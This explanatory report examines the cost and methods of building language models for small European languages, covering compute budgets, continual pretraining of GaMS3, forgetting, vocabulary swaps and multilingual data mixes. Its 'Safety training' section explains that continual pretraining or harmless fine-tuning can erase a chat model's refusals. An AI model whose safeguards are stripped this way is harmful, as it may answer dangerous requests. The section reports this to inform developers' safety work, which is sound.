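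These figures are not a minimum for Slovene text, because Portuguese was only a small part of SmolLM3's training and most of the 660 billion tokens were in other languages or program code. The threshold probably also changes with model size and text quality. Still, a model trained only on Slovene would fall well short of the threshold, even after four passes over the text. A team that pretrains from scratch therefore has to add a large amount of text in other languages, as Tilde and OpenEuroLLM did. It can instead adapt a model already trained on such text, for a small fraction of the cost.

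### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run, but a team usually needs many smaller runs first to choose its data and settings. Before training their 0.6-billion-parameter model, Corrêa and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. These trials used about 1,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity, almost twice the 873 used to train the final model.

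In larger trials, OpenEuroLLM and a partner project trained 38 models of 2.15 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens in a single language. OpenEuroLLM (2025) puts the computing time at about 3,000 GPU-hours per model, or 114,000 in all. Each model was trained on more text than is available in Slovene without repetition. The consortium then trained a series of similar-sized models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best share of text for each language, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*. With 40 times as much text, each of these would take about 120,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. Training eight of them would take more operations than training TildeOpen.

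*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the main training runs, which continued from the earlier model. The project received 9 million GPU-hours, apparently for version 1.5 only, since the electricity estimate for those hours is no larger than the one for version 1.0 alone. The other 7 million had to cover trials, evaluation, instruction tuning, some unlogged training and idle time, and other Swiss projects may have contributed more. A government that budgets only for the main runs could be short by a factor of four.

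Preparing the data can also take more computing time than training on it. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) announced 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo for generating training text in many languages, twice what TildeOpen's training took. *MultiSynt* from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and its member states run their shared supercomputers, lists another 500,000 node-hours on MareNostrum5 from December 2025. Each node there has four GPUs, so this adds 2 million GPU-hours. Other projects can use the resulting text too, so the work doesn't have to be repeated for every model.

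Instruction tuning needs little computing. *EngGPT2* used about 4,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours for all the training after pretraining, less than 2 per cent. Producing good examples is the expensive part. The EuroLLM team assembled about 10.6 million. For many of them, several other models wrote answers and another model chose the best. In a small language, people also need to check that such answers are correct and sound natural.

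Wages are another cost. The paper on TildeOpen has eight authors. If they worked on the model full-time for two years, at an assumed 70,000 euros a year each including taxes, their wages would come to about 1.1 million euros. Part of the work is monitoring the training run, because an unnoticed fault can waste days of work by hundreds of processors. TildeOpen's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, jumped often enough that the team had to make smaller adjustments to the parameters.

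Finally, models go out of date. Prelude's knowledge ends with 2025, so it was almost a year out of date when it was released. A new version can continue training from an existing model instead of starting from random parameters. The Apertus team did this for version 1.5, released about a year after the first, and used about a third as many GPU-hours as the original run. Such updates are cheaper, but they still require a budget, a team and access to a supercomputer every year or two.

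### How teams get free supercomputer time

Few of the teams behind these models rented processors at market prices. EuroHPC JU regularly invites applications for time on its supercomputers. A team describes the model it wants to train, states how many hours it needs and explains why its software will run well on the machine. Experts then review the application. Successful research projects pay nothing and receive a fixed number of hours on a particular machine, which they must use within a set period.

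Awards vary a great deal in size:

- EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* lists 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo for a model centred on Italian, or 1.2 million GPU-hours.
- OpenEuroLLM (2025) won 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for experiments, through a Finnish call for applications.
- Fraunhofer IAIS's *Breakthrough for generative AI research in Germany and Europe* (2024) reports 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum5 for EuroLingua-GPT, a German and Swedish project.
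- OpenEuroLLM received over 10 million GPU-hours across LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum5 and the German machine Jupiter in December 2025.

At 2 euros per hour, the supercomputer time granted to OpenEuroLLM in December is worth about 20 million euros. Much of Europe's pretraining runs on public supercomputers, and the projects' own accounts don't include the value of that time.

Free computing time comes with constraints. The Italian-centred project had two months to use its award, which meant keeping more than 200 nodes running day and night. A team may lose part of its time if its data is not ready when the period begins. It also has to use whatever processors the machine has. LUMI's are made by AMD, while most training software was written first for Nvidia's, so moving a project between machines can take weeks of work.

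A small country can still succeed with a great deal of public help, as Latvia's Tilde did when it trained a 30-billion-parameter model. Tilde took part in an EU-funded competition for large AI models, received time on LUMI from EuroHPC and got further money from Latvia's share of the EU recovery fund. Its model is a partial exception to Magnus Sahlgren's remark in AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025) that "no single actor can match the resources required to train models of this size." His point is stronger for the series of large models that OpenEuroLLM plans.

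The next model will have 32 billion parameters. If it is also trained on 10 trillion tokens, it will need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three and a half times as much as Prelude. That would use 8 million of the 10 million GPU-hours at the speed of TildeOpen's run, but less than 2 million at the speed of Apertus's. The plan therefore depends heavily on how much of the grant is on the newer machines. ELLIS Institute Tübingen already expects the project to need more computing time.

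### How far this is from the frontier

The developers of the strongest commercial models rarely publish their training compute. One official yardstick is the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Prelude took one eighteenth of that amount, and even Apertus took only two thirds.

Frontier developers passed it years ago. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 900 times as much as Prelude. The largest runs of 2026 have probably used more. If all its processors ran as fast as those used for Apertus, OpenEuroLLM's whole grant would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP, one fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Even at Vergnes's very low cost per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost over 300 million dollars, not counting the trials.

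## How is an existing open model taught a small language, and how well does it work?

Teaching a foreign open model a small language takes continual pretraining and then instruction tuning. For the Slovene model GaMS3-12B, the continual pretraining took about one thirty-seventh of the operations needed to train TildeOpen from scratch. GaMS3 handles Slovene clearly better than the model it started from but seems worse at mathematics. The method helps most when the starting model is weak in the language. Careless training can make a strong model worse, sometimes even in the language being taught.

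### Three stages of pretraining

Vreš and colleagues built GaMS3 from Google's Gemma 3 because the 27-billion-parameter version did better on Slovene tests than the other multilingual open models they considered. They adapted the 12-billion-parameter version in three stages.

| Stage | Tokens | Longest text the model sees at once | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text | 12.8 billion | 65,000 tokens | The same texts in English and Slovene |
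| Main stage | 100.9 billion | 65,000 tokens | 49% Slovene, 28% English, 22% Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian |
| Long documents | 20.1 billion | 131,000 tokens | 39% Slovene, 31% English, 30% Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian |

The first stage eases the change from Google's mostly English training text to a mix dominated by Slovene. In some documents, each English paragraph is followed by the same paragraph in Slovene. For example, "Simplify the following sentence" might be followed by *Poenostavi naslednji stavek*. The model will predict *stavek* more easily if it connects the word with "sentence", so training strengthens that connection. Other documents put a whole text before its translation, or keep the two apart.

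About 90 per cent of this parallel text is the English Wikipedia paired with a machine translation. Most of the rest comes from the European Union's translators. The team had used the same step for earlier GaMS models with promising results. It reports no run of GaMS3 without the step, so how much the step contributed is uncertain.

The model learns most of its Slovene in the main stage. The English texts, which include mathematics and program code, preserve its earlier abilities, and the texts in related languages support its Slovene. Training on shorter texts would have been faster, but the team did not want to weaken Gemma 3's ability to take in 131,000 tokens at once. The team chose a length of 65,000 tokens, which still fitted on the processors of the Leonardo supercomputer.

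For the last stage, the team doubled the length and kept only its best text, including recent university theses, news from January 2024 to July 2025 and translated mathematics. It also added translated requests and answers to prepare the model for instruction tuning.

A small technical mistake can spoil such a run. Gemma models perform much worse when a text does not begin with a special start token, and the training software would have cut documents at random points, leaving many pieces without the token. The team therefore split long documents itself, at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections.

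### Two rounds of instruction tuning

The first round used about 108,000 examples, five sixths of them in Slovene. The commercial models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each wrote about half of a set of 54,000 requests and answers, some on topics from a list and some based on Slovene news, theses and Wikipedia articles. The team added translated mathematics, science and programming tasks, and about 1,900 questions on Slovene words and usage.

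The second round, with about 88,000 conversations, was meant to make the model more pleasant to talk to. Most were translations from English. An early version tended to answer English questions in Slovene, so the team left about 20,000 conversations in English.

Tuning can matter as much to users as the pretraining before it. Two earlier 9-billion-parameter GaMS models differ only in their tuning examples, yet on the website where Slovene speakers compare answers, one ranks among the worst and the other fourth, above GPT-4o. A bad rating from users is therefore weak evidence that continual pretraining failed.

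### What the adaptation cost

By the formula C ≈ 6 · N · D, the three stages took

6 × 12 billion × 134 billion ≈ 10²² FLOP.

Training TildeOpen took 3.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations. The saving in processor time was proportionally smaller than the saving in operations. The team used about 140,000 GPU-hours on Leonardo and about 1,100 on the university's own machines, and Nvidia allocated it another 40,000 on its cloud service. If the team used all of that allocation, the total was about 181,000 GPU-hours, or about one eighth of TildeOpen's 1.5 million. At 2 euros per GPU-hour, that would cost about 360,000 euros.

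Each processor averaged about 15 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for TildeOpen. One likely reason is that the software split every copy of the model across eight processors, but each of Leonardo's servers holds only four, so servers constantly had to exchange data mid-calculation. To save memory, the processors also repeated some calculations instead of storing the results. At TildeOpen's speed, the same training would have taken about 40,000 GPU-hours. A country planning to adapt a model should therefore fund some engineering work before paying for processors.

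The total leaves out the computing needed to read scanned pages, translate Wikipedia and rewrite web pages. But a team can spend much less. Bednár and colleagues adapted the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to Slovak with 10,000 GPU-hours on Leonardo, worth about 20,000 euros. They describe the result as nearly as fluent as a native speaker, but they base this on reading its output, which gives little evidence of its knowledge or reasoning.

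Takase and Honda argue that adaptation has no cost advantage over training from scratch, because a given amount of Japanese training raised scores on Japanese culture by about as much whether it came at the start or later. If the same is true of Slovene, a team cannot teach a model about Slovenia more cheaply by adapting an existing one. But the team still gets the general abilities that Google paid for, which it would have to pay for itself if it started from scratch. Adaptation therefore remains far cheaper for a small country.

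### How good is GaMS3?

The table compares GaMS3 with the model it started from and with the larger Gemma 3, on tests machine-translated into Slovene. Native speakers corrected four of the translated tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | GaMS3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science (corrected) | 69 | 77 | 75 |
| Harder school science (corrected) | 45 | 53 | 51 |
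| Applying science facts (corrected) | 35 | 39 | 37 |
| What a pronoun refers to (corrected) | 66 | 71 | 67 |
| Everyday physical tasks | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Sensible endings (HellaSwag) | 47 | 51 | 52 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 85 | 85 | 86 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74 | 69 | 80 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58 | 54 | 59 |

Vreš and colleagues ranked ten models on every test, counting TruthfulQA twice because it has two scoring methods. GaMS3 had an average rank of 4.25, where 1 is best, compared with 6.30 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 27B reached 3.20 without any adaptation. Training on Slovene therefore brought the smaller model close to one more than twice its size. That is useful to an office with a single graphics card, but an office with better hardware could run the larger Gemma.

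GaMS3 beat even the larger Gemma on all four corrected tests, but on only one of the five uncorrected tests, and by less than half a point. Translation errors in the uncorrected tests may hide the benefit of better Slovene. The corrected tests also cover different subjects, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

GaMS3's scores fell on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. These were the only tests whose prompts included worked examples, and the team suspects that the model handles the longer prompts poorly. It may instead have lost some ability to reason about numbers. Running both tests without the worked examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

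The gain is easier to see in translation from English. Gemma 3 12B replied in the wrong language 16 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GaMS3. GaMS3 scored 0.70 on COMET, which predicts human ratings. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.61, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.67 and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.72. However, GaMS3 cut about 2 per cent of its translations short, a higher rate than either Gemma model.

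On the Slovene comparison website, GaMS3 had won 61 per cent of its comparisons by 13 January 2026, excluding ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro had won 78 per cent, Gemma 3 27B 66, GPT-4o 59 and Gemma 3 12B 43. GaMS3's result is based on only 95 votes, so its margin of error is at least 10 points either way. Its lead over Gemma 3 12B is probably real, but its rank relative to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o is uncertain. The team noticed that commercial models did better on requests that needed reasoning, and those models have improved a great deal since.

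### Forgetting

Continual pretraining can damage a model's English, mathematics and general knowledge because it changes the same parameters that hold them. Training adjusts those parameters to lower the loss on the new text, and a loss measured only on Slovene does not penalize getting worse at anything else. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

The usual protection is replay, which means mixing in text like that of the original training. For the main stage of GaMS3, the quantity to lower was roughly

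L = 0.49 · L(Slovene) + 0.28 · L(English) + 0.22 · L(related languages).

A change that improves Slovene at the expense of English now raises the second term, so training is less likely to make it. Ideally the replayed text would come from the model's original training data, but Google has not published Gemma's, so the Ljubljana team used public English data from Nvidia.

*Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested the effect of replay by adapting small Mistral models to Swedish journalism, using 14.6 million articles from the Swedish publisher Bonnier News. The models were scored on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines and answering quiz questions. Training on news alone lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 39.7 to 37.0, even though the tasks were journalistic. When 30 per cent of the news was replaced with equal parts of program code, English and general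 Swedish, the model scored 41.5. One mixture with English and Swedish but no code scored slightly below the original model, which suggests that differences of a point or so are unreliable.

Another protection is to limit how far the parameters can move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original table of parameters, W, and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + B · A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A 32 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as W. This limits how the correction can change W.

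Borggren and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model both ways, with replay in each case:

| 8-billion-parameter model | Newsroom tasks | General Swedish tests | Facts about Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 41.6 | 58.7 | 20.6 |
| All parameters trained | 44.1 | 45.9 | 40.8 |
| LoRA | 44.5 | 57.4 | 42.2 |

Both versions learned a lot about Sweden. Training all the parameters lowered the model's score on general Swedish by almost 13 points, while LoRA lowered it by just over one. The largest drops were on machine-translated tests, but poor translation cannot explain them, because the model was scored on the same faulty tests before this training. Earlier studies found that LoRA can also limit what a model learns, so it is not always the better method.

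Teams that adapt a model by training all its parameters usually change them less at each step than they would when training from scratch. They do this by lowering the learning rate, a number that affects the size of each change. Corrêa and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴ when they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Portuguese model from scratch, but 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ when they adapted a Qwen model of the same size.

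Such precautions can work well. Shmidman and colleagues trained all the parameters of their Hebrew models on text that was one-quarter English. The 24-billion-parameter model's average score on three English tests fell only from 76.1 to 74.8. These tests cover common sense and school science, so they would not measure a decline in mathematics like the one GaMS3 may have had.

### Changing the vocabulary

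An adapted model normally keeps its original tokenizer. A tokenizer suited to the new language would let the model process each page with less computation, but every new token would need initial values in the model's token table.

Corrêa and colleagues replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of Qwen 3 with their own Portuguese one of 49,000 tokens. Many tokens occur in both vocabularies and can keep their rows. To fill in the others, the team used a second model, the donor, which already had rows for all the Portuguese tokens. The method first describes a missing token's row in the donor as a weighted sum of a few shared tokens' rows:

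d(new) ≈ α₁ · d(shared₁) + α₂ · d(shared₂) + … + αₖ · d(sharedₖ).

It then applies the same weights to Qwen's own rows for those shared tokens:

q(new) = α₁ · q(shared₁) + α₂ · q(shared₂) + … + αₖ · q(sharedₖ).

This works because the tables of different models arrange the shared tokens in similar patterns. If the donor's row for the Portuguese word for "kitchen" lies between those for "room" and "cooking", the word's row in Qwen's table should lie roughly between them too. The calculation needs no training. The new token table also has about two thirds fewer parameters, which reduced the largest model from 4 to 3.7 billion parameters.

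Right after the swap, the models still did fairly well on exam questions but worse on the easier tests, which depend more on predicting natural Portuguese. Training on 50 to 100 billion Portuguese tokens more than made up for the drop on the easier tests. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the largest model rose from 52.5 to 57.4 on the easy tests and fell from 63.2 to 61.0 on the hard ones. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Corrêa and colleagues used no English in this training, so the small losses on the hard tests could come from the new vocabulary or from ordinary forgetting.

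The risks are greater if a team chooses poor starting embeddings for the new tokens. Vreš and colleagues point to early Chinese versions of Llama, which lost knowledge because their makers added tokens without transferring anything from the embeddings of the old ones. A narrower vocabulary also makes the model less efficient in every language it no longer covers. The team kept Gemma's tokenizer for GaMS3, although it had replaced OPT's for its first model. Keeping the original tokenizer seems sensible when it already handles the language tolerably well.

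Adapting an existing model does not always work well. SEA-LION v4.8, a Singaporean adaptation of two Nvidia models to Southeast Asian languages, kept a tokenizer that needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil text as an earlier SEA-LION model's tokenizer. SEA-LION's developers think more training text cannot fully overcome this limit.

### When adaptation makes a model worse

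Japanese is a large language, but developers have adapted enough models to it to compare the results. Takase and Honda tested four of these models against the originals. The table gives each score before and after adaptation.

| Adapted model | Starting model | Mathematics in English | Mathematics in Japanese | Japanese quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 → 76.8 | 53.2 → 60.0 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
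| Bakeneko 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 84.0 | 48.4 → 51.2 |
| ABEJA 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, chat version | 87.2 → 90.8 | 76.0 → 32.8 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
| ELYZA 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, chat version | 87.2 → 61.6 | 76.0 → 69.2 | 49.9 → 61.7 |

ABEJA's model lost more than half its score on mathematics in Japanese, but its score on mathematics in English rose, so it is unlikely to have forgotten the mathematics. Perhaps it wrote its Japanese answers in a format the scoring program did not recognize, or reasoned badly only in Japanese. ELYZA's model lost more in English than in Japanese, which looks more like ordinary forgetting. Both models learned a lot about Japan, so a developer who tested only that knowledge would have judged the adaptation a success.

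These comparisons do not isolate the effect of continual pretraining, because every team also did its own instruction tuning. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) come closer in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a controlled study of Québec French. They used LoRA to train nine models on exactly 30 million tokens each, changing only the starting model or the mix of text. One test covered the meanings of 4,633 regional expressions.

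With formal text, the weaker models tended to gain most. CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, rose from 27.5 to 35.7. The two models with the highest starting scores got slightly worse, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 1.4 points and Qwen 2.5 14B losing 2.2. They probably knew many of the expressions already, so training on a little extra text did more harm than good.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models. For CroissantLLM, doubling a mixed collection to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points. Removing literature from the collection lowered the score by 5.4 points, while removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference. In Norway's Mímir experiment, by contrast, fiction seemed to do slight harm. Both results can be right, because the first test covered regional expressions,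 which are common in old novels, and Mímir tested other things. Whether books are worth paying for therefore depends on what a country wants its model to know.

Khan and colleagues also found losses on individual tests that an average would hide. Training on formal text cut CroissantLLM's score on a French reading test from 56.2 to 37.7. In a separate series of experiments, they started with a mixed collection of text and gradually replaced half of it with standard French. The reading score recovered from 40.8 to 50.1, but the score on a film review test fell by almost 8 points, so the average across four French tests hardly changed.

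Even the loss on held-back text, the measure that training lowers, can be misleading. When CroissantLLM was trained without literature, it predicted Québec French better than in any other run but had nearly its lowest score on the expressions. The researchers think removing the novels simply made the remaining text easier to predict.

The Québec figures are not a reliable forecast for Slovene or Estonian, because Québec French is a regional variety of a language the models already knew, and GaMS3 was trained on more than 4,000 times as much text. The safer lesson is to test each ability separately before and after training. Results for Portuguese, another large language, are also mixed. Corrêa and colleagues cite two families of adapted models with large gains, and other attempts with modest gains or even losses.

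### Weak and strong starting models

Shmidman and colleagues adapted three models of different origins and sizes to Hebrew, training each on about 130 billion tokens in the first phase. Their average scores on six Hebrew tests show how much the starting model matters.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Nvidia Nemotron Nano 12B | 53.7 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 66.0 | 72.5 |

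The Nvidia model improved most, but after training it was only about as good as the Mistral model had been before training. Its finished chat version still did slightly worse than Google's unadapted Gemma 3 12B at summarizing and translating into Hebrew, but far better at adding vowel marks, for which the team had special training data. The team had a good reason to choose the Nvidia model, since its design needs less memory for long texts. But a country that only wants the best Hebrew or Slovene should test many starting models before adapting one.

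The SEA-LION v4.8 results complicate the idea that weak models gain most, because two models that started with almost no Burmese gained very different amounts. The one with 30 billion parameters rose from 3 to 11 points in that language. The one with 120 billion rose from 5 to 31, although it had less continual pretraining (33.5 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion). A bigger model may learn more from the same text. But both models were later trained on the answers of a much larger Nvidia model, which could account for much of the difference.

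### Safety training

Developers mostly use instruction tuning and preference training to teach a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and respond carefully to someone in distress. A base model has had little or none of this training. GaMS3 started from Google's base version of Gemma 3, so it didn't receive the safety training that Google gave the chat version.

The Ljubljana team had to supply its own safety examples. It added 459 written by people, about half a per cent of the data in the second round of tuning, and plans to write more. Some of the translated conversations probably contain refusals too. Without preference data, the team could not train the model to favour a safer answer over a riskier one. It used all 459 examples for training and reports no safety test. This may be acceptable for a tool that summarizes documents inside a ministry, but the ministry would have to test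 the model in Slovene before using it in a public chatbot.

Starting from a chat version would not solve the problem, because the adaptation may remove the model's safeguards. Borggren and colleagues cite research in which continual pretraining practically erased a model's ability to follow instructions. Refusing a request is part of the same learned behaviour. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples made chat models more likely to answer dangerous requests. They studied instruction tuning, and continual pretraining changes a model much more.

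A team can try to put the lost behaviour back. One method takes the difference between the original developer's chat and base versions and adds it to the adapted model:

adapted chat model = adapted base model + (original chat model − original base model).

When Borggren and colleagues did this with their 8-billion-parameter models, the score on newsroom tasks rose from 44.5 to 46.0 for the model trained with LoRA, but fell from 44.1 to 38.6 for the model with all parameters trained. Training all the parameters had changed the original model more, so the difference may no longer have fitted. The researchers did not test whether refusals came back.

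The lack of preference data is easier to fix. Shmidman and colleagues translated 150,000 English pairs of better and worse answers into Hebrew, but they had filtered refusals out of their instruction data. Corrêa and colleagues used Qwen models to help create about 28,000 Portuguese pairs, some of which teach the model when to refuse. A Slovene team could do the same for general dangers, but it would still need people in Slovenia to write examples about local matters, such as which crisis line to recommend or which slurs and extremist slogans to recognize.

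## Can one shared model serve many small languages?

A shared model can write small languages well if it has enough parameters and enough training text in each language. TildeOpen, the best example, makes fewer language errors in Latvian and Estonian than other open models of similar size, but it answers fewer knowledge questions correctly than Google's Gemma 2. EuroLLM-22B has a similar weakness. Languages with almost no text, such as Latgalian, have no affordable alternative to a shared model, but they benefit much less from one.

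### Do languages help or crowd each other?

Countries that pool their efforts pay for one training run and one team instead of several. Training on one language can also improve the model's performance in another, an effect called transfer. But the languages have to share a fixed number of parameters, and training on Bulgarian changes parameters the model also uses for Latvian. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "curse of multilinguality".

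The curse is easiest to see in narrow tasks. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), researchers trained models of the same size to standardize informal spelling in ten languages. Most languages did best when the model was trained on only one to four languages, and more data did not make up for the harm from adding others. A larger model would probably handle more languages.

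Competition between languages in a shared model may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would take no more extra room than going from 1 to 10. The trained models in the study still got worse as languages were added, and how much worse depended on the data and computing power.

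Model size seems to matter a lot in instruction tuning. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding languages to the tuning examples usually helped or did no harm, and that languages with little text gained most. The only clear decline was in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on one of two tasks.

The largest study of pretraining is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that the loss in each language is approximately

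L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponent 0.11 means that extra languages use up some of the model's capacity. The exponent −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help.

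By this formula, a developer who wants to go from 5 languages to 20 without losing quality needs a model with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less text per language. Training compute rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Training four separate five-language models would take 4 times the compute of one, so pooling saves only about 4 per cent of the compute. The saving in text matters more for small languages, because developers can rent more processors but the supply of text in a language such as Latvian is limited. The formula assumes that every language gets the same amount of text, which is rarely true.

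Pooling saves much more compute on the English, mathematics and code that every general model needs. Prelude's training includes about 8 trillion tokens of this material. If five countries each trained such a model, between them they would train on those 8 trillion tokens five times.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less competition between languages. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, with English always making up 40 per cent of the training data. Adding languages did not noticeably worsen performance in English or in the languages already in the mix, as long as the languages other than English kept their natural proportions. Competition therefore seems mild in models of a few billion parameters or more, but seems a bigger concern for a country that wants a model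 small enough for a phone.

### Who gets how much of the text

The table compares the makeup of four shared models' training text. "Smaller European languages" excludes English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, but includes Polish and Dutch.

| Model | Tokens in training | English, mathematics and code | Smaller European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 4 trillion | About 55% | About 9% (360 billion tokens) |
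| TildeOpen | 2 trillion | 34% | 32% (640 billion tokens) |
| Apertus | 15 trillion | About 60% | Part of the other 40% |
| Prelude 9B | 10 trillion | About 80% | Part of the other 20% |

The EuroLLM figures are approximate because they combine descriptions from Vreš et al. and Bergmanis et al. Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Hindi together get 14 per cent, more than all the smaller European languages combined.

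Percentages can exaggerate the differences. Slovene's share of TildeOpen's training text is about three times its share of EuroLLM's, but EuroLLM was trained on twice as much text. TildeOpen's Slovene text therefore comes to roughly 26 billion tokens, and EuroLLM's to roughly 18 billion. Prelude's 20 per cent comes to 2 trillion tokens, as many as TildeOpen was trained on in all languages, though German and French probably account for much of it.

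Foroutan and colleagues tested whether other languages suffer from a high share of English in the training data or from having less text of their own. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40 per cent and fell once it passed 50 per cent. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, even 60 per cent English did almost no harm. English therefore harms a small language only when it replaces text in that language. Prelude's mix could thus be harmless, although its 80 per cent share of English is beyond what they tested in this way.

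Builders keep so much English partly to make up for a shortage of text in the smaller languages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) supports this view, finding that mixing in other text brought no benefit when text in the target language was unlimited.

English is also an unusually helpful partner. Longpre and colleagues measured how much faster or slower a model learned one language when half its training text was in another. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16. Languages helped each other more when they shared an alphabet or were related, as Swedish and Norwegian are. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments with Slavic languages, English was as good a supporting language as Russian until the supporting language made up more than half of the text. Above that share, Russian was slightly better, and combining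 the two was best.

Users also expect a model to handle English, mathematics and programming, and most good text about mathematics and programming is in English. So even developers with plenty of text in their own language include a lot of English text in their training data. The trial mixes for the German model Soofi S, described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), were 90 to 93 per cent English.

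A project can limit how much English its model is trained on. Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025), in *MiniLingua*, trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 13 European languages and kept English below 40 per cent of the training data. Their model did better than a EuroLLM model with a larger training budget at summarizing, classifying and answering questions. The two models also had different instruction tuning, so the lower share of English may not be the reason.

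### How Tilde made its mix more even

Tilde tried to treat languages equally at three points, beginning with the tokenizer. Its team trained a tokenizer on sample text, then used it to split the same sentences in 17 languages, including Estonian, Latvian, Slovene and Serbian. If a language needed too many tokens, the team gave it more of the sample and trained the tokenizer again, until the counts were similar. The team gave less weight to the other languages, with Icelandic, Irish, Maltese and Latgalian each getting 20 million bytes, or about half a per cent of the sample.

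Next, Tilde repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times. That still left 177 billion tokens of French and only 23 billion of Latvian, so the team also varied the mix during training:

1. For the first 150 billion tokens, the model saw all languages about equally often.
2. For the next 1.35 trillion, the mix was closer to the natural one, so that the model could use the large amount of text in the larger languages.
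3. For the last 500 billion, the mix was even again.

The two even phases add up to 650 billion tokens, or about 19 billion for each of the 34 languages, ignoring other material. Most of the Latvian text would therefore have come at the start or the end. Icelandic had only 3.9 billion tokens in total, so the phases must have been only approximately even for the smallest languages.

It is uncertain how much the phases helped. Bergmanis and colleagues credit their sampling for the model's good results, but the models they compare it with also differ in size, training text and tokenizer. Foroutan and colleagues directly tested the order in which a model trains on languages, for example by using English alone for the first quarter of a run. Every schedule ended with about the same loss in the smaller languages.

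But all those schedules ended with the same mix, whereas Tilde changed the mix at the end. Foroutan and colleagues also noticed that a model temporarily got worse at earlier languages whenever new ones were added. If recent text has that much influence, an even final phase could help small languages more than an even start. Training a second TildeOpen without the phases would settle the question, but it would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours.

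Countries that share a model also share its makers' editorial decisions. To keep out Russian state propaganda, Tilde sorted its Russian text into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5 per cent of the documents. Bergmanis and colleagues cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated false stories from one pro-Russian network in about a third of their answers. But such a coarse filter must also remove honest Russian writing on those subjects.

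### Better grammar, but not more knowledge

Tilde asked two professional editors in each language to mark the errors in text generated by three base models. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with three for a preview version of EuroLLM-22B and almost ten for Gemma 2 27B. In Estonian, TildeOpen's error rate was slightly higher than in Latvian, but just over half of EuroLLM's and less than a third of Gemma's.

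The editors read between 2,100 and 4,000 words per model in each language, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the Latvian results. At these rates, TildeOpen would have made at most 27 errors in its 2,652 words, and EuroLLM about 63 in 2,116. A bigger worry is that Tilde tested its own model and used only two editors per language.

Results on the automatic tests are similar. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over many languages, and includes ALIA, a 40-billion-parameter model from Spain.

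| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM-22B (preview) | ALIA | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
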